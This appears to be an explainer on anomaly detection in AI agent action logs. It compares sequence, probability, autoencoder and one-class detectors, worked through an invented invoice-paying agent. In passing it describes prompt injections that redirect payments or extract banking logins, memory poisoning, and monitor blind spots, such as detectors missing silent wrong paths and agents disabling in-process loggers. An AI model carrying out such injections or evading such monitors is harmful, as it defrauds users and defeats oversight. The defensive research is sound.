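# Anomaly detection in AI agent action logs, and explanations of alerts written by language models

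## What is an agent action log, and what counts as an anomaly in it?

Anomaly detection in AI agent action logs means using software to search records of what AI agents did for behaviour that departs from what their operators expect. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software, for example to look up a customer, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill. Each such request, with its arguments and result, is a tool call. A run (also called a trajectory, trace or session in papers) is one execution of a task, from the first logged event to the last, and the action log is the stored record of the run's steps. A detector is a program that scores runs or single steps and flags some of them. Each flagged run or step is an alert. Somebody then has to work out what the alert means, but agent logs are long and tedious to read, so some teams pass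 the alert to another language model, the explainer, which describes what the agent did and why it looks odd.

Most of the research is very recent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and classes only nine under anomaly detection. Meanwhile, agents have moved from reading things to changing them. The share of their tools that directly edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

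### What the log holds

Consider an invented example: an agent that pays a company's invoices. In a normal run it makes four tool calls. It calls `read_invoice` to open the document, `lookup_vendor` to fetch the supplier's stored record, `check_order` to compare the invoice with what the company ordered, and `schedule_payment` to book the transfer. A full log of that run would hold:

- the model calls, meaning the text that went into the language model at each step and the text that came out;
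- the tool calls, with their arguments (a vendor number, an amount) and their results (the vendor's record, a payment reference);
- the start and end time of every step, and whether it ended in an error;
- token counts, tokens being the word fragments in which models read and write and by which vendors charge;
- identities: which agent and which version of it, which model, which user started the run;
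- permissions, for instance that this agent may edit vendor records but may pay out no more than 5,000 euros at a time;
- sometimes the agent's stated reasoning, such as a plan it wrote out before acting.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, has much the same list but adds interventions by human operators, which matter a good deal here.

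Wang and colleagues found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs, times and the identity of the run, but fewer keep reasoning or permissions. This is because a program can record a tool call by observing it, but somebody has to write extra code to expose the agent's plan or link a call to the rule that allowed it. Some tools try to fill the gap afterwards. Watson, one of the systems in the survey, reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs. This reconstruction is an inference, and anyone who stores it with the original entries needs to label it as one.

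### Traces and spans

Much of the software that collects these records follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. Its basic unit is the span, which stands for one piece of work with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains how spans fit together. Every span has its own identifier, plus a trace identifier that it shares with all other spans from the same request. A span that belongs to a larger operation also stores the identifier of that operation's span, its parent. The span with no parent is the root and covers the whole request. From these few fields a program can rebuild the run as a tree, even when the pieces come from different machines. The invoice agent's normal run would look roughly like this:

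```
invoke_agent invoice-payer          (root span)
├── chat                            (model picks the next step)
├── execute_tool read_invoice
├── chat
├── execute_tool lookup_vendor
├── chat
├── execute_tool check_order
├── chat
└── execute_tool schedule_payment
```

The start times give the order of the calls, but the tree does not show where data came from. If the account number in `schedule_payment` came from the invoice's text instead of the vendor database, the tree would look the same. The difference would appear only in the arguments and results.

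Each span also has a status, which newcomers easily misread. The default value, "Unset", means that the operation finished without an error, but it may still have been a mistake, such as a payment to a thief's account. A search for failed spans therefore finds crashes and timeouts but misses actions that were wrong but caused no error.

OpenTelemetry has drawn up conventions for naming the fields in agent logs. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the root span in the diagram, with fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the tokens used. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the tool calls, and recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier. The tool's arguments and results are opt-in, as are the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, because such content is bulky, often sensitive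 and sometimes subject to privacy law. A company that wants the content can put it on the spans or, as OpenTelemetry advises for live systems with sensitive data, store it separately and record only a reference. By default, the invoice agent's log would show that it called `schedule_payment` but not the amount or the payee. A detector that reads such a log can check which tools the agent used and in what order, but very little else. The April 2026 edition of the conventions also has no field on the tool span for permissions or approvals.

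These names are not final. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development", and had not officially released them as of 21 August. When an upgrade renames a field or splits one span into two, a detector trained on the older logs may flag every new run as anomalous.

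Logs can use the same name for different things. Wang and colleagues warn that two records can have the same structural type and still describe different things. For example, one framework might log a payment call when the agent asks for a transfer, and another when the bank confirms it, so "payment" would have two meanings in a dataset that combined their logs.

### Where the recording happens

Developers can record an agent from inside its own software or from a point that its traffic passes through.

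Recording from inside the agent usually means using a wrapper, a few lines of code that run before and after each function and record its inputs and outputs. The wrapper can access the agent's working state, so it can capture plans, calls to local tools and the links between steps. It misses anything that happens outside the wrapped code. If a tool starts another program and that program opens a network connection, the log has one entry for the tool and none for the connection. Wrappers also depend on a particular agent framework. Because they run in the same environment as the agent, an agent that can execute arbitrary code might in principle alter or disable them.

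A gateway is a server between the agents and the models or tools they use. It records every request that passes through it, whichever framework produced the request, and runs outside the agent's control. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, so its list of the product's limitations is fairly credible. According to that list, a gateway cannot record planning, document retrieval or tool work inside the application, or calls that bypass it. It also receives requests without much context, so somebody has to match each one to the run it came from. AgentSight, another system in the survey, intercepts activity at a deeper level by placing small monitoring programs in the operating system, where they observe both the agent's exchanges with its model and the effects on the machine.

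The choice of recording method affects what a reviewer can find out about the invoice agent. If the vendor database is behind the gateway, the gateway reliably records any change to it, but not why the agent made the change. If the vendor list is a local file, the gateway doesn't record changes to it. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine both kinds of recording, although this seems the obvious solution.

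Cost is a reason to log less. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that when a bank uses agents to take on new clients, logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical to store and process. Even a bank willing to pay would find the records scattered among companies that do not share them. They advise logging heavily where the stakes are high and lightly elsewhere. This is a sensible way to control costs, but it can hurt detection because later analysis cannot recover what was never logged. Leaving out entries within a run is worse than skipping whole runs, because if one entry in ten is missing, some ordinary invoice runs will seem to lack their order check.

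Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products that EU safety law already covers.

### Unusual, failed, forbidden, harmful

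Suppose the detector flags one run of the hypothetical invoice agent. The agent called `read_invoice`, `lookup_vendor`, `update_bank_details` and `schedule_payment`. Unlike in the normal run, it changed the vendor's bank details and did not compare the invoice with the order.

This looks like a well-known fraud, in which a criminal sends a genuine-looking invoice with a new account number. It might also be a prompt injection, an attack on the agent itself in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a case in which text on a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details. Or the vendor may really have changed banks, and a clerk may have called to confirm the new account and told the agent to go ahead. The log does not show whether anyone approved the change. *EU AI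 Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging for high-risk systems, argues more generally that records of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people delegate to a system and oversee it.

At this point it helps to keep apart four descriptions that people tend to run together.

A run is *unusual*, or an anomaly, if it departs from past or expected behaviour, even if nothing is wrong with it. For example, if the invoice agent receives its first Danish invoice and calls a translation tool, the run is unusual but fine.

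A *failed* run does not achieve its goal. Failures can be routine and predictable, as when the order database goes down every Monday morning. They can also be silent, with no error or crash, for example if the agent pays the right sum to the wrong supplier.

A *forbidden* run breaks a rule. Suppose company policy requires an order check for every payment, but the agent has skipped it for small invoices since its first day. Those runs are forbidden, but they look normal to any detector trained on them.

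A *harmful* run does damage, and it may break no rule. For example, if a fraudster gets both a false order and a false invoice into the system, the agent will make all four usual calls in the usual order and pay the invoice.

The flagged run is certainly unusual, and it is also forbidden if the policy on order checks applies. Whether it failed or did harm depends on who owns the new account, which the log doesn't show. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a verdict on a run always rests on a reference standard, such as past runs, the task's goal or a written policy, and that the same run can satisfy one standard and violate another. Their table of the nine anomaly studies shows how loosely the field uses the word "anomaly", since two of the studies look for execution failures, five for safety risks and two for both. In all nine, the final target is a failure or a risk. The detectors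 use unusualness as evidence of it, and how good that evidence is varies by setting.

### One event, an order of events, many runs

Anomalies also differ in how much of the log one has to read to see them.

Some anomalies are visible in a single event. If an agent that normally pays a few hundred euros makes a payment of 480,000 euros, a check on one field will catch it, provided that the log includes the tool call's arguments. A call to a tool that the agent has never used before is equally easy to spot.

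Other anomalies appear only in the sequence of calls. Each call may be familiar while the sequence is wrong, as when the agent schedules the payment before checking the order. A missing step also belongs here, since no single entry in the log is odd. In the flagged run, the missing `check_order` call may deserve more attention than the bank change. If the company's agents update bank details a few times every week, `update_bank_details` is not surprising by itself, but it is still odd that the agent changed an account and paid into it without looking at the order.

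The third kind of anomaly is visible only across runs. For example, thirty runs in one month might each change a different vendor's bank details after a proper order check. Each run would pass on its own, but all thirty send money to the same new account. To find this, a detector has to group runs by account number, agent or user, so the log must include identities and arguments. The same difficulty arises when several agents share a task. If one agent updates the vendor record and another pays the invoice, neither agent's log contains both actions. Wang and colleagues conclude that labelling single runs, agents or steps is inadequate for problems that arise between them. They cite AgentLeak, a study of privacy in multi-agent systems, in which private data could leak through messages between agents even when the final output contained none.

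### Counting hits and misses

To measure a detector, researchers test it on runs they already know to be normal or anomalous and count its correct and incorrect results. The invented figures below describe 10,000 runs of the invoice agent, of which 100 contain real anomalies, such as payments to the wrong account.

| | Real cases | Normal runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
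| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of alerts that are real cases, is 80 / 278, or 29%. Recall, the share of real cases that the detector flagged, is 80 / 100, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of normal runs that the detector flagged, is 198 / 9,900, or 2%.

All three describe the same detector on the same day, and the last one sounds the best. A false positive rate of 2% here means that seven alerts in ten are false, because normal runs outnumber real cases by 99 to 1. The share of real cases among all runs is called the base rate, and it strongly affects how many of a team's alerts are false. Accuracy is nearly useless at such a low base rate, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of runs correctly, compared with 97.8% for this detector.

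The table also depends on a threshold. Most detectors give each run a score, and the operator decides how high a score must be to raise an alert. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more normal runs. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen normal run, with ties counting as half.

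Suppose a detector scores three real cases at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal runs at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each real case with each normal run gives twelve pairs. The case at 0.9 scores higher than all four normal runs, and the other two each score higher than three. The detector therefore ranks ten of the twelve pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 10 / 12, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many future alerts will be real.

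These numbers can't be interpreted without knowing what the researchers counted as a "real case". If the vendor in the flagged run really had changed banks, the alert would be a hit in data labelled for unusual runs but a false positive in data labelled for harm. Two papers can therefore report very different precision for effectively the same detector. The unit of scoring also matters. When whole runs are scored, a detector gets a hit for flagging the right run even if it did so because of the wrong step.

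### From the log to a decision

When an agent acts, for example by starting a payment, the logger records some of what it did. The detector scores the record and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. The explainer then reads the alert and part of the log, and writes a few sentences of explanation. A person uses these to decide whether to stop the payment, let it through or investigate further.

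For the invoice agent, the explainer might write that the agent changed the vendor's bank details and scheduled a payment without checking the order, apparently because the invoice contained an instruction to do so. This explanation restates actions from the log, then adds a claim about their cause that the log may not support. The detector may also have given the run a high score for a different reason. The reviewer has to judge all of this at once, usually with other alerts waiting. Srikumar and Nguyen note that such reviews require knowledge of the business as well as skill in sorting alerts. Here, an accounts clerk would know to check the change with the vendor by calling the phone number that was on file beforehand.

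## How do detectors learn normal behaviour from past runs?

In 1987, long before anyone logged an AI agent, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection, the discovery of break-ins from a machine's own records. A system built on her model keeps a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour, compares every new record with it, reports large deviations and updates the profile as the user's habits change. The system needs no list of known attacks. This is still the main reason to use the approach for agents, because operators can rarely predict how an agent will fail but usually have records of many successful runs.

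### Short sequences of calls

People's habits vary a lot, so Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues studied programs instead in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They chose programs that run with administrator rights, which do a narrow range of things and can cause the most damage. They recorded each program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, read from it and so on. System calls are roughly like an agent's tool calls. A complete run rarely repeats an earlier one exactly, but the order of calls over short stretches was very consistent.

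Their method first goes through normal runs and records in a database which call followed which, and at what distance, up to *k* calls ahead. It then goes through a new run and counts the pairs that are missing from the database. A run of *L* calls contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, so dividing the count by this total gives the percentage of pairs that are missing.

Suppose the invoice agent has completed 1,000 runs. In all of them, `lookup_vendor` came straight after `read_invoice`. The next call was `check_order` 980 times, `schedule_payment` 18 times and `update_bank_details` twice. `check_order` came straight after both updates, and `schedule_payment` always came straight after `check_order`. The flagged run went from `read_invoice` to `lookup_vendor`, `update_bank_details` and `schedule_payment`. With *k* = 3 it contains 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 pairs, and five of them occur in the past runs.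 The exception is `update_bank_details` followed immediately by `schedule_payment`. The run's mismatch rate is one in six, or 17%, and the mismatch is where the order check should have been.

Forrest and colleagues sent 112 varied test messages through the mail program sendmail, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 stored pairs. They estimated that this database covered about one in two million of the possible patterns, which left many others that could reveal abnormal behaviour. Ordinary runs of other programs, checked against the sendmail database, had mismatch rates of roughly 5 to 32%, and the method also detected several known attacks. It ignored the calls' arguments and timing, so an invoice agent that made its four usual calls but paid the wrong account would have a mismatch rate of zero.

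### Measuring surprise

The database of pairs records which pairs have occurred, but not how often. It therefore treats the step from `lookup_vendor` to `update_bank_details` as normal, even though that step occurred only twice in 1,000 runs. A probability model keeps the counts, so it can treat rare steps differently from common ones.

The simplest version estimates the probability of each call from the call just before it. A step that has never occurred would get a probability of zero, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from limited data, so a common remedy is to add one to every count. With five tools, the probability that call *b* follows call *a* is then

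P(*b* | *a*) = (times *b* followed *a* + 1) / (times any call followed *a* + 5)

The surprise of a step, in bits, is −log₂ P, where P is the step's probability. A step with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit, and a step with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of ten. The run's score is the sum of the surprise of all its steps.

| Step | Past count | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
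|---|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` → `lookup_vendor` | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,001/1,005 | 0.006 |
| `lookup_vendor` → `check_order` | 980 of 1,000 | 981/1,005 | 0.035 |
| `check_order` → `schedule_payment` | 982 of 982 | 983/987 | 0.006 |
| `lookup_vendor` → `update_bank_details` | 2 of 1,000 | 3/1,005 | 8.39 |
| `update_bank_details` → `schedule_payment` | 0 of 2 | 1/7 | 2.81 |

A normal run uses the first three steps and scores about 0.05 bits, while the flagged run uses the first, fourth and fifth steps and scores about 11.2 bits.

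The gap is large, but three-quarters of the flagged run's score comes from the bank update. The missing order check adds only 2.8 bits, because two past updates are too few to establish that an order check always follows. If there had been 200 updates, all followed by a check, the missing check would add 7.7 bits. A run that updated the bank details and then checked the order would score 9.6, not far below the flagged run. Anyone who sees only the total might reasonably blame the update, although Forrest's method flags the step after it on the same data.

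This model also bases each prediction on only one previous call. DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues published in 2017, replaced the table of counts with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence item by item and carries a summary forward. The network takes the types of the last few log entries and assigns a probability to each type that could come next. DeepLog raises an alert if the next entry's type is not among the *g* most probable, where *g* is a number the operator chooses. With *g* = 2, a well-trained DeepLog would accept `check_order` or `schedule_payment` after `lookup_vendor` and raise an alert at the bank update; with *g* = 3, it would accept the update too. A second part of DeepLog predicts the values inside entries, such as amounts or durations, and raises an alert if the prediction error is outside the usual range.

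LogBERT, by Haixuan Guo, Shuhan Yuan and Xintao Wu (2021), hides some entries in a sequence and predicts them from the entries on both sides. It counts the hidden entries whose true type is not among its top candidates, and flags the sequence if there are too many. Using both sides makes the hidden entries easier to predict, since a call between `lookup_vendor` and `schedule_payment` should nearly always be `check_order`. Because it needs the later entries, LogBERT is better suited to reviewing finished runs than to stopping one halfway.

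Newer detectors apply the same idea to the full text of the entries. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, describe CAPTAIN, which looks for long-running break-ins in ordinary computer logs. A small language model, trained only on harmless logs, reads each entry along with a compressed summary of the entries before it. CAPTAIN then computes the entry's perplexity, which is based on the average surprise per token:

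perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ ln *q*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens, context) )

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the entry and *q* is the probability the model gave to each one. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, while a perplexity of 10 means that its uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Entries from an attack tend to come in bursts, so CAPTAIN smooths the scores over time before comparing them with a threshold.

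In an agent's log, a detector like this could pick up an odd account number or a strange sentence in an argument. However, every new invoice also contains names and numbers that weren't in the model's training data, so harmless entries become more surprising too. Averaging surprise over a run can hide odd steps. The flagged run's 11.2 bits average 3.7 per step, but if the same two odd steps occurred in a run of 30 otherwise predictable steps, the average would be under 0.4. Using the total instead can make long runs look anomalous even if nothing is wrong with them, because surprise adds up over the steps.

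### Autoencoders and LumiMAS

A run can make the usual calls in the usual order and still take ten times as long as it should, or produce text unlike anything the agent has written before. Autoencoders can combine such evidence. An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle. Its first half, the encoder, compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original. Training on normal runs makes the rebuilt list as close to the original as possible. Since the middle is too narrow to hold everything, the network ends up storing the regularities that normal runs share. It rebuilds a run that breaks them badly, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score:

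error = (1/*d*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

where *x* is the original list of *d* numbers and *x̂* is the rebuilt one.

Suppose an autoencoder takes two numbers for each invoice run, the tokens used and the time taken, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. In normal runs they rise and fall together, so the autoencoder can rebuild both from one stored number. It rebuilds a run at +1.5 on both almost unchanged. A run at +1.5 for tokens and −1.5 for time is rare only in its combination of values. The autoencoder rebuilds it as roughly 0 and 0, which gives a mean squared error of (1.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 2.25.

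*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of this kind for teams of agents, and an explainer for its alerts. The logging layer records when the application and each agent start and end, along with every model call, tool call and error. It uses the same event types for two agent frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, so the detector does not depend on either. Three autoencoders then process the log.

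The first autoencoder takes 35 execution features for each agent, such as duration, gaps between steps, token counts, failed tool calls, the number of different tools and the length of the output. The second takes the text that the agents' models wrote. A small language model turns each output into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Both autoencoders use LSTMs because a run is a sequence of any length. The third joins the compressed lists from the first two and tries to rebuild the joined list, so it can detect when an agent's text and activity do not match in the usual way.

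The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested the detectors on sets of 200 runs, half of them anomalous. An accuracy of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing. The table gives their results for CrewAI applications whose agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Prompt injection is direct if the attacker's instructions are in the user's request and indirect if they are on a web page that the agent reads. Memory poisoning plants false information in a database that the agents consult.

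| Failure | Execution features (accuracy) | Text (accuracy) | Combined (accuracy) | LogBERT (accuracy) | Combined (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.506 | 0.116 |
| Bias | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.508 | 0.326 |
| Direct injection (mean of three attacks) | 0.713 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.238 |
| Indirect injection | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.060 |
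| Memory poisoning | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.477 | 0.734 | 0.654 |

LogBERT looks for unusual sequences of events, and it reads only the event types, not the text of outputs. In the indirect attack, a malicious page led the agent through one deceptive link after another, which added extra tool calls to the log, and LogBERT classified 96% of the runs correctly. A hallucination, meaning an invented or unsupported statement, changes the words in an output but not the sequence of events, so a hallucinated answer and a correct one can look identical to LogBERT. Its recall on hallucinations averaged 0.42 over five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.51, which suggests that some of the trained models flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing.

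The better results on hallucination come from an application that Solomon and colleagues designed for this test, partly to show how a hallucination affects measurable features such as running time. Execution features alone did well there, but they may do worse in applications where a wrong answer takes no longer than a right one. When the agents used o3-mini, the runs were shorter and the combined detector's accuracy on hallucinations fell to 0.605.

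The combined detector had an average false positive rate of 0.267 across the seven scenarios (counting the three direct attacks separately). The paper calls this low, and it is lower than the averages for LogBERT and the model judges, but more than one normal run in four still raises an alert. At that rate, the 9,900 normal invoice runs in the earlier example would produce about 2,600 false alarms instead of 198.

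Combining the two kinds of evidence also has less support than Solomon and colleagues suggest. They describe the combined detector as the most stable of their three, but when their results are averaged in the same way, the text detector has higher accuracy (0.771 against 0.750) and a lower false positive rate (0.245 against 0.267). On memory poisoning, the combined detector did worse than guessing, apparently because the execution features added noise to an attack that shows mainly in the text. When the researchers instead fed both kinds of feature into a single autoencoder, accuracy on memory poisoning rose to 0.719, but results on hallucination and bias got worse.

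Speed is a clearer advantage. The combined detector took 0.057 seconds per decision on average. The fastest model judge, GPT-4o with instructions to look for anomalies in each agent's inputs and outputs, took 8.4 seconds and had a fee for every token. A company could afford to score every run with the combined detector. But several of the detector's features, such as total duration, can be measured only after an agent has finished. If the invoice agent has already scheduled the payment, a fast score helps only if the bank transfer is held until the run has been scored.

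### One-class methods and silent failures

Autoencoders are one way to learn from normal runs alone. Another is to draw a boundary around the normal runs and flag whatever falls outside. Support vector data description (SVDD) does this by treating each run as a point, with one coordinate per feature, and finding the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal points. In its basic form it chooses a centre *a* and a radius *R* to minimise

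*R*² + *C* Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖*x*ᵢ − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack terms ξᵢ let a few training runs lie outside the sphere, so that one extreme run does not enlarge it, and *C* sets the penalty for runs left outside. A new run raises an alert if its distance from the centre is greater than *R*. In practice, SVDD usually transforms the features first so that the boundary can curve around groups of runs.

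The alternative is supervised learning, which needs labelled examples of both normal and anomalous runs, and these are hard to get. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers that apply language models to software logs, lists limited labels as one of the field's persistent problems. Researchers have had far less time to collect labels for agent logs.

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, compared the two approaches on a stock-market assistant and a research-and-writing assistant. They generated runs with several language models and with system prompts of varying quality, then reduced each run to 16 features, including token counts, durations, and the numbers of steps, distinct agents and distinct tools. XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many small decision trees, reached accuracies of 98.0% and 94.8%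 on the two assistants respectively. SVDD, which learned from normal runs only, reached 96.5% and 89.6%. K-means clustering, which used no labels, reached 85.3% and 83.0%.

Training without labelled anomalies lowered SVDD's score by only 1.5 points on one assistant and about five on the other. That is encouraging, but its significance depends on how the runs were labelled. A run counted as anomalous if it departed from the path an expert had laid down for that request, called the same agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. Runs with recorded errors are not silent failures in the usual sense. The rule on repeated calls is also close to the detectors' features. A run has repeated a step if its total number of steps is greater than its number of different steps, and these two counts were among the features that most influenced both detectors. High accuracy on runs with repeated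 calls therefore shows mainly that the detectors recovered the labelling rule.

The missed cases are more informative. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 plus three others. Pathak and colleagues found that the hard cases were short runs that had quietly taken the wrong path, with no repetition and no error. Their step counts, durations and token counts looked like those of normal runs. These are the real silent failures, and a small number of misses overall says little about how many of *them* the detectors caught. (The paper gives the size of the stock-market dataset as 4,275 runs, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725.)

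### Catching loops

Repeated calls are a common and expensive way for agents to fail, and a program can look for them without learning from past runs. The silent-failures study counts any second call to the same agent or tool as a cycle. This rule is easy to apply but too strict for many jobs, since an invoice that covers three orders needs three `check_order` calls. A better check also compares arguments and results, so it accepts those three calls because their order numbers differ, but flags three identical calls that return the same error as a probable loop. To find a loop of several steps, such as `lookup_vendor`, `check_order`, `lookup_vendor`, `check_order`, the program compares the latest two calls with the two before them, then the latest three with the three before those, and so on. These comparisons need the arguments and results, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out of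 the log by default.

LumiMAS includes less strict versions of the same check among its 35 features. One feature counts consecutive repeated actions, and another is the entropy of an agent's actions, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each action's share of the total. An agent that calls four tools once each has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that makes nine of its ten calls to the same tool has about 0.47 bits. Because the autoencoder learns the usual values for each application, it can avoid flagging repetition in an agent that always repeats itself.

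Average surprise is a poor loop detector by comparison, because once a model has learned that a failed lookup often leads to another lookup, even the fiftieth repetition has low surprise.

### Checking the plan against the task

All of the detectors so far compare a run with other runs, without taking into account what the user asked for. This is a weakness because whether a call is right can depend on the request. For example, `update_bank_details` is the right call if a clerk has asked for the new account.

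Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, addresses this with a network that has two branches. One turns the description of the task into a list of 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order and summarises them in a list of the same length, from which a decoder then tries to rebuild the steps. Training minimises

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The reconstruction loss, based on the same idea as in LumiMAS, penalises sequences that are badly put together. The contrastive loss pulls each task towards its own plan and pushes it away from the plans for other tasks in the same batch. For a task *t*, its own plan *s*⁺ and another task's plan *s*⁻, the contrastive loss is max(0, distance(*t*, *s*⁺) − distance(*t*, *s*⁻) + 1), which falls to zero once the right plan is closer than the wrong one by at least 1. The other tasks' plans serve as the wrong answers, so training needs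 no examples of real failures.

Advani measured performance with the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Training with both losses gave an F1 of 0.92 on validation data, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive loss alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction loss alone. Simpler methods that averaged the embeddings of all steps reached at most 0.69 in the main test, because one bad step has little effect on the average. Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while the model judges took at least 557. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, probably because 128 numbers are too few to summarise a long sequence.

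The test data are less convincing than the design. GPT-5 created the anomalies in the main test by inserting one to three wrong steps into good plans, such as closing the music app in the middle of a task about music charts. Real failures are often less obvious. Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and adds two outside collections of failed runs, on which recall was 0.86 and 0.92. But neither collection contains normal runs, so false alarms can't be measured on them, and a detector that flagged every run would have a recall of 1.

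### Setting the threshold

A simple way to set the threshold for any of these detectors is to score a batch of runs that someone has checked or has good reason to believe are normal, and take a high quantile of the scores. With *n* scores in ascending order and a target false positive rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)*n*, rounded up, and the detector flags any run that scores above it. The batch should be separate from the training runs, because detectors usually give lower scores to runs they were trained on.

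Suppose a fresh batch of 1,000 trusted invoice runs has the same mix as the first. The 980 ordinary runs score 0.05 bits, the 18 that skip the order check score 5.7, and the two that update bank details and then check the order score 9.6. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score, which is 5.7. Only two trusted runs are above it, so the actual rate is 0.2%. For a target of 2%, the threshold drops to 0.05 and 20 runs are above it. No threshold gives a rate in between, because the 18 runs that skip the order check all have the same score. The suspicious run, at 11.2, raises an alert at both thresholds.

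The choice of trusted runs matters more than the arithmetic. If the policy on order checks applies, 18 of these "trusted" runs broke it, and at the 1% target the next run that skips the check will pass without an alert. The number of runs matters too. The threshold for a target of one false alarm in 1,000 would depend on the one or two highest scores in this batch, and could easily be different with another month's batch.

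Solomon et al. and Advani instead chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a validation set with known anomalies. Unlike a quantile of normal scores, this method accounts for missed anomalies, but the threshold it gives depends on the proportion of anomalous runs in the validation set. When half of the runs are anomalous, as in LumiMAS's sets, a false alarm lowers precision only slightly, so the threshold with the best F1 may produce many false alarms. This probably explains part of the 0.267. If only one run in 100 were anomalous, the same method would give a much higher threshold.

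### When the agent changes

A detector learns normal behaviour for one version of the agent. Forrest and colleagues expected each database of normal behaviour to be specific to a program's version, its configuration and the way people used it. Ma and colleagues point out that ordinary software logs keep changing with updates and new settings. An agent's logs can also change because an operator may replace the language model, rewrite the instructions or add a tool at any time.

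Solomon and colleagues tried two such changes on a trip-planning application. Rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised the false positive rate only from 0.250 to 0.270. Adding a weather tool new to the detector raised the rate to 0.890, and the detector still caught every real anomaly only because it flagged almost everything.

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a sixth tool, `translate_invoice`, and the agent uses it on its first Danish invoice before carrying on as usual. With six tools in the formula, the step from `read_invoice` to `translate_invoice` has a probability of 1/1,006, or 10.0 bits, and the step from there to `lookup_vendor` has a probability of 1/6, or 2.6 bits. This harmless run scores 12.6 bits in total, which is higher than the suspicious run's 11.4 bits when recalculated with six tools.

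Retraining takes little computing time. LumiMAS's combined detector took about 4.6 minutes on a graphics processor, or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. Collecting new normal runs takes longer. A company that pays 50 invoices a day would need 40 days to collect the 2,000 runs that the researchers simulated for each application. Meanwhile, it would have to put up with the alerts or do without the detector.

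Retraining automatically on all of the agent's runs from the past month can lead the detector to score a fraud as normal. Suppose the invoice agent updates bank details and pays without an order check in 50 more runs, and all of them go into the training data. With the original five tools, the score of such a run falls from 11.2 bits to about 4.5, below the threshold of 5.7, so the next one raises no alert. The safest rule is to keep flagged runs out of the training data until somebody has cleared them.

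Forrest and colleagues handled version changes by rerunning their set of standard messages on each operating system and configuration, which gave every variant its own database from the start. The owner of an invoice agent could do the same with a few hundred stored invoices and a test copy of the payment system, rebuilding the baseline before each new version goes live. Real invoices will be more varied than the stored ones, so the first weeks would still bring extra alerts.

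## How are the order and meaning of tool calls checked?

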